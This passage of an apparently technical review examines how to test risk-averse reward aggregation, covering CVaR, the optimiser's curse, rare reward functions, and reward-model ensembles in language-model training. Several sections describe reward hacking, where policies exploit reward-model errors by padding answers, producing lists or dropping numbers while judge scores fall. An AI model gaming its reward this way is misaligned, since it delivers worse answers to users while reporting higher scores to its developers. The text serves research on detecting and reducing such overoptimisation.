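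Putting more weight on the worst cases doesn't always improve performance on them. In Pointmass, the policy trained at λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable when nearly all the weight fell on the worst cases. Replacing CVaR with the entropic risk measure, which changes more smoothly, gave similar results.

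The size of the trade is informative because the definitions don't fix it. If all the sampled functions agreed, the two policies could be identical and the trade would be zero. The machine task shows that when the agent believes breakdowns are rare but cause large losses, protecting against them can sacrifice little return compared with the losses it prevents.

A stronger test would use *held-out* reward functions, which come from the same belief but played no part in optimisation. The conservative policy could then score worse than the mean-based one even on the conservative measure. Brown and colleagues' sampling method produces each reward function by slightly changing the previous one, so for beliefs like theirs the experimenter should start a separate run to keep the new functions from closely resembling the old ones. For an ensemble, the experimenter has to train more networks or leave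 some out of optimisation.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues could have run such a test on their image tasks without new training. Each run with N = 10 used only 1,000 of the 2,000 networks, so the other 1,000 were available for comparing 1-of-10 with 10-of-10. Their plots of returns during training can't replace this test, because each policy's curve uses the k worst functions for that policy's own setting.

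### The optimiser's curse

Scores on the optimisation samples are also too high on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces James Smith and Robert Winkler's 2006 examples of this problem. Suppose several options are equally good, and each has an estimated value that is right on average but has a random error. The option with the highest estimate probably ranks first because of a favourable error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

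The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the winner's average overestimate is at least zero. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses equally good candidates whose scores accumulate step by step. It splits the expected excess of the highest score into nonnegative contributions from each step and attributes the bias to selection alone.

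Suppose ten policies are equally good, and their returns vary across reward functions with a standard deviation of 10. If the experimenter scores each policy on its own 100 draws, each mean has a typical error of 1, and the highest-scoring policy looks about 1.54 points better than it is. With 2,000 draws each, the excess falls to about 0.34. CVaR is more vulnerable to this error because it uses only part of the sample. In the machine task, it averages only 20 of the 2,000 sampled functions, and a fresh sample would give a different 20 with different extreme costs.

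Differences between the options' true values reduce the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces figures from a faulty simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54, not 0.22. Scoring all policies on the same reward functions also helps, because a sampled function with unusually high rewards then raises every policy's score instead of favoring one.

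The curse also applies to settings that researchers choose after seeing results. Javed and colleagues report TrashBot and *Boxing* only at the best value of λ. For TrashBot, selection can't explain the whole gap. PG-BROIL beat mean aggregation by 6.8 pieces. If they had tried ten equally good settings, with an error of 1.3 pieces in each average, the best-scoring one would have looked only about 2 pieces too good. The size of the advantage in *Boxing* is much less certain, because it comes from three training runs with a standard deviation of 13.5.

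Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value, which pulls extreme estimates back. Choosing the option with the highest resulting average then removes the optimizer's curse, provided the beliefs are correct. An agent that averages over an exact and correct belief therefore needs no extra pessimism to avoid disappointment on average. In practice, the agent averages over a finite number of samples from an approximate belief. Fresh samples reveal the error from using too few draws, but because they come from the same belief, they don't reveal its mistakes, including errors that all members of an ensemble share.

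### Rare reward functions

A test can also miss the bad cases entirely. Suppose the belief assigns 5% probability to reward functions that make some action disastrous. The chance that none of them appears in 20 independent draws is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Reward functions drawn | Chance of missing a 5% type | Chance of missing a 1% type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
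| 300 | Almost 0% | 5% |

If a type of reward function has probability p, an experimenter needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. That is 60 draws for a 5% type and 300 for a 1% type. Estimating the average return on the worst 5% of functions takes many more than 60 draws, since only three of 60 sampled functions would fall in that group.

If a sample in Pointmass missed the −500 value but contained the others in their correct proportions, crossing the grey region would appear to be worth about 32 per step instead of 5, with a worst case of −40. A conservative agent and a tester who shared this sample would both underestimate the danger, and the tester's table would not reveal the error. The experimenters avoided this problem by giving the agent the exact probabilities. For TrashBot, their Bayesian REX implementation kept only 20 sampled reward functions. If PG-BROIL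 used the same 20, its worst 5% was a single function.

The 1-of-20 agent of Mohammedalamen and colleagues is less likely to miss a rare type of reward function than its name suggests, because it draws a new set of 20 in every round. A type with a 5% probability would be missing from only about 36 of the 100 rounds. The risk depends on the size of the whole ensemble, and 2,000 networks would almost certainly include even a type with a 1% probability. The five reward models that Coste and colleagues normally use would miss a 5% type about three times in four.

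### Scoring under another belief

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues come closer to an independent test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They created 100 small grid worlds, each with its own true reward function and five short demonstrations, and inferred beliefs about the reward with three methods. ValueWalk is a slow sampling method whose 5,000 samples they treat as the correct belief. QVIRL, their own method, is a faster approximation. AVRIL, an older fast method, is overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of cells.

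For each method, they computed one policy that maximises the mean return and one that maximises the average of the worst 10% of returns. They then scored all the policies under the true reward and under ValueWalk's belief. Returns are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100 under the true reward. Returns under other reward functions can exceed 100.

| Policy | True reward | Mean under belief | Worst 10% under belief |
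|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best under true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

The ValueWalk policies are scored under the belief that produced them, so the CVaR policy was bound to gain in the worst cases and lose mean return. This was not guaranteed for QVIRL, whose CVaR policy gained only 0.7 points in the worst cases, well within the margin of error, and lost 16.8 points of mean return. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL represents the extremes of the belief less accurately than its average.

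They also write that optimising CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods, but their table shows the opposite for AVRIL, whose CVaR policy did far better on every measure. This gives some support to the argument that caution protects against a bad belief. But QVIRL's belief was also imperfect, and caution hardly helped it.

The policy in the last row is the best one under the true reward, but its mean return under the belief is much lower than that of either ValueWalk policy, and its worst-case returns are negative. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and this policy walks freely through cells that could be harmful under the belief. A policy-by-reward table measures how well a policy does under the agent's belief, which can differ greatly from its return under the true reward.

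### What caution costs

Critics of conservative aggregation argue that it gives up too much return in ordinary cases. An experimenter can examine this by training policies at several values of λ and plotting each policy's mean return against its CVaR. Brown and colleagues call the resulting trade-off curve an efficient frontier.

A user can calculate from two points on the curve how much weight they must put on the worst cases before the conservative policy becomes the better choice. That weight is the loss in mean return divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in CVaR.

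| Switch | Mean given up | CVaR gained | Weight on worst cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold to Safe | 1.6 | 11 | 13% |
| ValueWalk, mean to CVaR | 4.4 | 2.2 | 67% |
| QVIRL, mean to CVaR | 16.8 | 0.7 | 96% |

Safe offers a good tradeoff for anyone moderately worried about bad cases. QVIRL's conservative policy is overcautious by almost any standard, since it suits only a user who cares about little except the worst 10% of cases.

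These switches compare the two ends of a curve, and a policy in between may offer a better trade-off. When policies can randomise and the optimiser finds exact solutions, each extra unit of protection gives up at least as much expected return as the one before. The objection that a rule is too cautious is therefore strongest against rules that consider only the worst cases, and weaker against a mixed objective such as BROIL's, although the user still has to choose λ. In Pointmass, no user, however cautious, should want the λ = 0 policy, which is a simpler reason to plot several values of λ.

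The return an agent gives up by being cautious should also shrink as it learns more. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a version of this for uncertain transitions. An agent that uses CVaR underestimates the value of its policy on average, and by more when it is more risk-averse, but the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. An experimenter could check for the same pattern with uncertain rewards by adding data and redrawing the trade-off curve. The data would have to be about those rewards, since more pictures of digits would not help an agent learn the reward for labelling a boot.

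## Scoring language models with a reward they were not trained on

Language-model researchers look for mistakes in an agent's belief by optimising a policy against one reward and scoring it with another, because returns computed under the agent's own belief cannot reveal those mistakes. The policy is a language model, an action is a complete answer to a prompt, and each reward model is usually another language model that outputs a single score.

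Training on human preferences typically starts with a language model that has already learned from example answers. It writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one in each pair. A reward model then learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%.

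Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the unchanged language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *policy-gradient training*, most often with the PPO algorithm, the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A *KL penalty* usually limits the change by lowering the reward as the language model's answers become less like those it gave before this training.

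The Kullback–Leibler divergence in that penalty is also used to measure the amount of optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.5 for 32 answers, 3.2 for 64 and 8.4 for 12,500.

### When the training reward rises and quality falls

*Overoptimisation* occurs when a policy's score from its reward model keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Coste and colleagues give an example in which a policy trained on a single reward model was asked for the closest airport to Seattle. It named the right one and then repeated, in slightly different words, that the airport was a major hub for many airlines.

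A fall in quality goes beyond the optimizer's curse. If quality and the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, choosing from more answers would still raise average quality, though by less than it raised the scores. For quality to fall, the errors must grow larger than the real differences in quality among the highest-scoring answers, as when a reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers.

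To observe the fall, an experimenter needs a measure of quality other than the training reward. Human ratings at every stage would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a larger reward model in place of people. Their design works as follows:

1. Choose a large reward model as the judge.
2. Let the judge decide which answer in each training pair is better.
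3. Train smaller reward models on those decisions.
4. Optimise a policy against the smaller models.
5. Score the policy's answers with the judge, and plot both rewards against the divergence from the starting policy.

The judge in this design had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It had to be much larger than the models trained on its decisions because human preferences are presumably too complex for any reward model to capture fully. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it.

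### Five reward models and a larger judge

Coste and colleagues applied this design to ensembles in 2023, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a judge of 7 billion. They trained five reward models, usually of 44 million parameters each, on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Because human raters often agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, the team also ran a version in which 25% of the training labels were wrong. They compared policies optimised on the ensemble's mean, minimum or variance-penalised reward with policies optimised on each model alone.

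With correct labels, best-of-n selection under all three rules scored up to about 30% higher than the average single-model result. Averaging accounts for most of that gain, since the mean rule, which is the control for averaging, achieved it too. There was also little overoptimisation for the conservative rules to prevent, as Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce under these conditions.

With 25% wrong labels, the ensembles' advantage grew to about 75%. The judge reward eventually declined under mean aggregation as n rose towards 12,500, but not under the two conservative rules. This is the study's best-known evidence for conservative aggregation, but the decline had little effect on how often the final answers won. The table shows how often each ensemble's answer received a higher judge score than a single-model policy's answer to the same prompt, with 25% wrong labels.

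| Reward-model size | Method | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In the 44-million case, where the mean overoptimised, the variance penalty's win rate was 0.4 percentage points higher than the mean's, and the minimum's, at 58.3%, was 0.5 points higher. A win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse each answer is, so a few very bad answers could lower the average judge reward without changing the win rate much.

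The conservative rules had a clearer advantage under PPO. With the smallest reward models, mean aggregation was barely better than a single model, while the minimum won 57.9% of comparisons and the variance penalty 59.0%. Averaging cannot explain this difference, because all the rules used the same five models.

Differences in the KL penalty complicate some of these comparisons. In the main PPO experiment with wrong labels, Coste and colleagues gave each method the penalty that produced its best final performance, which was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for everything else. The curves therefore compare tuned combinations of a rule and a penalty. A separate experiment with no KL penalty compares the rules directly. The conservative rules reduced overoptimisation in that experiment but did not eliminate it, and they achieved higher final performance. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated overoptimisation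 with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

Choosing settings by final performance also means that the judge was not entirely withheld, because its scores, though not used in training, helped determine which policy was reported. A developer without a judge would have to choose the KL penalty some other way.

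The PPO results also come from few training runs. The main PPO figure averages three runs, but most of the others show only one because the experimenters had seen little variation between runs. Repeating the policy's training with the same five reward models would not show how much the results depend on those models.

Coste and colleagues also measured the variance among the five reward models' scores, which is closer to a measure of caution than the judge reward is. During PPO with wrong labels, this variance rose about 2.5-fold under mean aggregation but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The mean-aggregation policy moved towards answers on which the reward models disagreed, while the conservative policy largely avoided them. Some reduction was expected because the penalty subtracts exactly this variance, but the measurement confirms that the rule changed the policy's behaviour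 as intended.

### Where the reward models come from

The five models in that study began as copies of one pretrained language model. *Pretraining* is the long first phase in which a network learns from large amounts of general text, and *fine-tuning* is the shorter phase that turns it into a reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether an ensemble is less useful when its members share the same pretraining. They pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then build ensembles of five models that differed from one another in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

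They trained these models on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts and between a digital assistant's answers. All 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. For example, the largest summary models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The differences between these models became clear when one of them chose the best of 64 summaries. It gave its choices an average score of 2.88, while models from the same pretraining gave them 2.63 and models from other pretrainings gave them 2.35. An ensemble of models from the same pretraining would therefore have detected less than half of the overestimate that models from other pretrainings showed.

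A larger reward model, trained on the same human data, scored the answers. The table shows how often it scored the selected answer higher than one from the starting policy. The selected answer came from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for assistant answers.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | Pretraining seeds, minimum |
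|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

For summaries at the larger size, averaging five fine-tunings added 2.0 points, and switching to five pretrainings added another 2.7. Changing from the mean to a conservative rule then lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The conservative rules scored higher than the mean only for summaries with the smallest models, by a point or less. An experimenter who compared a conservative ensemble with a single model would have seen an improvement in every row and might have attributed it to caution.

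Policy-gradient training optimised more strongly against the reward models. The next table gives the judge reward for the assistant task with the smallest reward models. A lower KL penalty allows more optimisation.

| Ensemble and rule | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
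| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every row shows overoptimisation, since the judge reward falls as the penalty loosens. Subtracting the standard deviation helped a little when the models had the same pretraining and hurt when they did not. The published figures have no error margins, so the size of either effect is uncertain, but they do not support the idea that conservative aggregation reliably prevents overoptimisation.

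The minimum rule is sensitive to each reward model's zero point, which preference data don't fix because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles whose members were pretrained differently failed in ways that no aggregation rule corrected. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the posts became about twice as long. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The policy trained on the ensemble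 changed in much the same way as the policies trained on its individual members.

Suppose all five models give a list a score of 2 and a plain paragraph a score of 1.5, although the paragraph is better. The mean, the minimum and every k-of-N value are then 2 for the list and 1.5 for the paragraph. A penalty for disagreement subtracts nothing because the models agree, so all of these rules choose the list.

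Afrin and Shihab prove that no rule based only on the reward models' scores can always choose correctly. They compare two cases in which the scores are identical. In one, the list is better and the scores are right. In the other, the list is worse and every model's score for it is too high by the same amount. Any such rule makes the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

Most real errors are partly shared. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part of its own, then for J models Afrin and Shihab derive:

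variance of the mean score's error = shared variance + own variance / J

average disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

If the shared and independent parts of each model's error both have a variance of 0.5, a single model's error has a variance of 1. Averaging five models reduces it to 0.6 and averaging twenty reduces it to 0.525, but adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. The disagreement among the models rises from 0.4 with five models to 0.475 with twenty, but it measures only the independent part of the error, which averaging reduces. In one test with real reward models, averaging four models reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would have.

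Penalising disagreement could even steer a policy towards shared errors. The penalty makes it less rewarding to exploit one model's individual mistakes, which leaves the mistakes all the models share among the easiest ways to get a high score. Coste and colleagues measured a small rise in variance under their penalty, but this is compatible with both good answers and shared errors, which can be distinguished only by using the judge's scores.

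Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble err together because optimisation moves the policy far from the boundary between answers people prefer and answers they reject. An ensemble can represent uncertainty well near that boundary, but far from it all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A KL penalty can still help there, because it depends on how far the policy has moved and not on the scores. However, it also discourages real improvements.

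### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Coste and colleagues collected all their preference data before training the policy and left open whether ensembles would help developers who keep gathering more data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied that case in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy and the same kind of 7-billion-parameter judge. In each of four rounds, the judge labelled new answers from the latest policy, and they trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They repeated most conditions with eight random seeds.

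Training one reward model on the pooled preference data from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no significant gain over using only the latest one, and the different ways of combining models performed similarly. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, combining them by mean and by minimum both worked substantially better and came close to pooling the data.

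This is a weaker test of conservative aggregation than it first appears, because the ensemble grows from one member in the first round to four in the last, and its members were trained on answers from different policies. An old reward model may give a new answer a low score because its training data contained nothing similar, even if later data show that the answer is good. The minimum rule would then steer the policy away from that answer, even though the newer models were trained on the later data. Pooling the data worked well, which fits this explanation and suggests that more information can address uncertainty better than more caution.

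Afrin and Shihab made a more direct comparison in August 2026. They used school mathematics problems and checked the final answers with a program instead of a learned model. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models scored them. They then compared six rules for selecting a solution to each of 120 test problems. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 44 of those problems.

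| Rule | Problems with a correct solution selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus uncertainty penalty | 13 |

The other two rules, which adjust for correlated errors, selected 13 and 11 correct solutions. The conservative rules selected a correct solution for one more problem than the mean did, with a 95% interval from two fewer to five more. Combining models had a larger effect. Averaged over every possible choice of models, the full ensemble of five selected correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

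The result does not contradict the decline that Coste and colleagues saw under the mean, because they chose among 12,500 answers rather than 32. A larger search is more likely to select an answer that the reward overrates. Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much the winner's score can exceed its quality grows with the square root of ln n, where n is the number of answers, so it is about 65% higher for the larger search. Their test also used a single task and a generator that solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

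Hahami and colleagues give a formula that includes these rules as special cases, and they use it to offer a theoretical reason for small differences between the rules. When they tie the amount of pessimism to the KL penalty, a heavy penalty makes all the rules behave like the mean. They expect the minimum to suit cases where the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, and they attribute the minimum's weaker results in *Helping or Herding?* to ensembles that were too small or too correlated.

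### Pessimism without an averaging control

Several recent studies evaluate pessimistic methods without comparing them with the ensemble mean, so they cannot show whether pessimism works better than averaging. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the minimum and the variance penalty as its ensemble baselines and omits the mean, on the grounds that the other two are more effective. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from a reward model's score in best-of-n selection. It tests the reward alone, the penalty alone and the two together, which separates their effects but does not include averaging an ensemble.

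*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to policies instead of reward models. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The resulting policy implies a reward, which is higher for answers that training has made more likely. Barla and colleagues split the preference data into two to four parts, train a policy on each, and combine the policies when generating text. For each possible next word, or piece of a word, they take the lowest probability that any policy assigns and then rescale the results to sum to 1.

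For example, suppose two policies give three possible words these probabilities:

| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second policy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

The minimum concentrates on the word that both policies support. Barla and colleagues prove that, with finitely many prompts and answers, the amount of data their method needs depends on how well the dataset covers the answers of whichever good policy the method is compared with. Ordinary DPO needs coverage of every answer a policy might choose, because an overrated answer that hardly appears in the data can mislead it.

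In the experiments, ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then declined, while the pessimistic ensemble levelled off. At each method's best point, the ensemble beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two rival methods. A 70-billion-parameter language model judged the comparisons.

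These experiments used one random seed and had no ensemble that averaged the policies' probabilities, so they cannot show whether the gain comes from pessimism or from combining several policies. For whole answers, Barla and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average probability. With two policies, their theory calls for a multiple of 1, which gives the minimum, but they found that 0.1 worked better. That multiple moves only a tenth of the way from the average to the minimum, which makes the missing comparison with a plain average more important.

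Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse. By "conservative" they mean how strongly DPO keeps a policy close to its starting point, not how an agent combines rewards. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model at three levels of conservatism, then optimised each version against the mean of three reward models and judged the results by accuracy on mathematics problems. They measured hacking as the accumulated excess of normalised training reward over normalised accuracy. It was 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism, 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest.

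The evidence for this paradox is weak. The perfect correlation that Sahoo and colleagues report cannot be statistically significant, because it is based on three numbers, and three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six. The gap between training reward and accuracy was also negative for most of training, which by their definition means accuracy had risen more than the training reward. Their measure excludes those periods and adds up only the positive gaps.

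In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because the study divides accuracy by its starting value, which must have been zero or almost zero in that run. The study's explanation is that stronger conservatism makes the policy's answers less varied, but the proof in its appendix reaches the opposite conclusion, and the measured variety was nearly identical at all three levels of conservatism. The study's warning may still turn out to be right, but its results aren't evidence against conservative aggregation, which it did not use.

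### What the judge measures

In the design of Gao and colleagues, the judge's scores are correct by definition because the judge also produced the training labels. It is unclear how closely this simulation resembles training on human preferences. For instance, Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, but human raters may make systematic mistakes, such as favouring long or confident answers. Every reward model trained on the raters' choices could learn the same mistake, and a conservative rule could not correct it.

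When people supply the labels, the judge is a separate model that can make mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, the judge matched the human choice on 79.5% of summary pairs and 71.5% of assistant pairs. It was trained on the same data as the reward models, so it could also share their errors and overrate a policy that exploited them. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a second judge, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those data. Ensembles still beat single models under the second judge, but policy-gradient training showed more reward hacking than it had under the first.

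Different judges may rank the same answers differently. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A ranking of aggregation rules on open-ended prompts could therefore depend on the choice of judge.

If a judge randomly underrates an answer, every reward model appears to overrate it by the same amount, so the judge's noise looks like an error that the whole ensemble shares. This may partly explain why four reward models seemed to be worth only 1.5. Afrin and Shihab show that a second judge can remove the distortion if the two judges' errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. The experimenter measures each model's error against each judge and calculates how the two sets of measurements vary together, so the judges' noise cancels on average. A program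 that checks answers and a learned judge are a more credible pair for this purpose than two similar language models.

Average judge reward can also hide the cases that matter most for caution. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of training and judge rewards, because averages don't show differences among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again late in training, even in rounds where the averages had come closer together. A comparison of conservative and mean aggregation could report the average judge reward over the worst 5% of answers, where a cautious policy should have its largest advantage. The main results of Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues are averages and win rates.

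Even a perfect judge would measure the quality of answers, not how the policy responds to uncertainty. These experiments mostly take their training and test prompts from the same collection, so the novelty comes from changes in the policy's answers during optimisation. The policy also has no equivalent of the help action. Barla and colleagues suggest one for future work, where the model would answer "I do not know" when its ensemble disagrees on a response. An experimenter could then count those answers on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, as in the image tasks, and use the judge to check whether the withheld answers would have been bad.

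## Ruling out luck, averaging and passivity

In every test described so far, an agent can look cautious for some other reason. An agent that asks for help with unfamiliar pictures might ask about familiar ones just as often, or its reward models might happen to be unusually pessimistic in that experiment. No single comparison rules out every alternative explanation, so experimenters need several controls.

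| Rival explanation | Control | Result to expect from a cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky run | Repeat the experiment and report intervals | The effect recurs |
| An unusual baseline | Train many single-estimate policies | The agent differs from nearly all of them |
| The benefit of averaging | Add an averaging control with the same belief | The agent is more careful than the control in novel situations |
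| General passivity | Test familiar situations too | The agent acts almost normally there |
| A fixed liking for one action | Change that action's reward, or remove the action | The agent uses the action less when it pays less, and finds another way to limit losses when it is gone |

The image study included the last four controls and part of the first. The driving results lack speeds for familiar roads, the lava experiment had no averaging control, and the plant study reported its averaging control only in an appendix.

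### An unusual baseline

The 2,000 single-estimate policies of Mohammedalamen and colleagues varied too much for a single policy to have been enough. After training on 10% of the digits, the policies asked for help on 0.23% of test digits on average, with a published spread of 3.87 percentage points, presumably a standard deviation. A spread 17 times the average suggests that a few policies were extreme. If three policies asked for help on every test digit and the other 1,997 hardly ever asked, the figures would be almost exactly the same.

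A network whose training failed might ignore the picture and predict each action's average reward, which is about 0.1 for every digit and 0.25 for help. Its policy would then always ask for help. An experimenter who happened to pick that network as the only baseline would conclude that an agent with no regard for uncertainty asks for help more than any cautious one.

### A fixed liking for help

Changing the reward for help shows whether an agent responds to that reward, but not whether it gives extra weight to bad cases, because a mean-aggregation agent that overvalues help also responds. Suppose some of the reward models favour one label for a picture and the rest favour none. The 1-of-20 agent asks for help unless more than about 93% of the models favour the label. A mean-aggregation agent that plans as if the reward for help were 0.93 instead of 0.25 does exactly the same.

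An experimenter can tell a cautious agent from one that simply likes help by offering a choice that does not involve help. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends small diagnostic environments that isolate the one property under study. Here, the agent could choose between two labels, where all the models predict a reward of 0.5 for the first, while 60% predict 1 for the second and 40% predict 0. Mean aggregation picks the second label, which averages 0.6, however much the agent likes help, while the 1-of-20 rule picks the first.

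### Matching the rate of asking

The easiest way to rule out passivity is to compare the agent with one that asks equally often but at random. Suppose the 1-of-20 agent sees an even mixture of clothing and digits, one picture at a time. It asks about 89% of the clothing pictures and 2.83% of the digits, or roughly 46% of all the pictures. The second agent asks about each picture with a probability of roughly 46%, whatever it shows.

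| | 1-of-20 | Coin-flipping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about novel pictures | 89% | 46% |
| Asks about familiar pictures | 2.83% | 46% |
| Asks overall | 46% | 46% |
| Gap between novel and familiar | 86 points | 0 points |
| Share of requests that concern novel pictures | 97% | 50% |

The totals are identical, so the evidence of caution is the gap. The total also depends on the share of novel pictures. If only a tenth were novel, the 1-of-20 agent would ask about 11% of all pictures, but its gap would still be 86 points.

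The averaging control has a gap as well, so an experimenter who wants the effect of conservative aggregation should subtract it:

effect = (novel rate − familiar rate) for the conservative agent − (novel rate − familiar rate) for the averaging control

For handwritten letters, this gives (68 − 2.83) − (3 − 0.02), or about 62 points.

The same comparison works without a help action. In the unmonitored half of the plant room, moving from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10 cut total watering of ordinary plants and the 100 plant by about 17%. A robot that watered both kinds 17% less would have watered the 100 plant about 1.02 times per episode, but the 1-of-10 robot watered it 0.75 times. In the driving task, the matching comparison would be a car that drives at the conservative policy's average speed but slows down at random times. If the conservative car hit no fewer obstacles than this one, the conservative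 car's low speed would explain its safety record.

### Risk–coverage curves

A large gap shows that the agent asks in the right kind of situation. An experimenter can also check whether it asks about the right cases within familiar situations. The method comes from *selective prediction*, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. *Coverage* is the share of cases the classifier answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the classifier becomes more willing to decline.

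Asking for help is a way of declining, so the published digit results give points on such a curve. They come from the image-by-image regime with a help reward of 0.25. The ensembles trained on 1% of the data also had noise in their rewards.

| Policy | Coverage, full data | Wrong answers, full data | Coverage, 1% of data | Wrong answers, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 99.98% | 0.59% | 99.7% | 3.6% |
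| 5-of-10 | 99.59% | 0.52% | 98.4% | 3.9% |
| 1-of-10 | 98.28% | 0.34% | 95.5% | 6.0% |
| 1-of-20 | 97.17% | 0.31% | 94.2% | 7.7% |

Asking at random lowers coverage but leaves selective risk unchanged. If the averaging control trained on the full data asked about 2.8% of its digits at random, 0.59% of its remaining answers would still be wrong. For the 1-of-20 agent the figure is 0.31%, so it tends to ask about the harder digits. It is still far from ideal, since an agent that asked only about the digits the averaging control gets wrong would make no errors at 99.4% coverage.

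With 1% of the data, the policies that ask more often also get a larger share of their answers wrong, the opposite of the expected trend.

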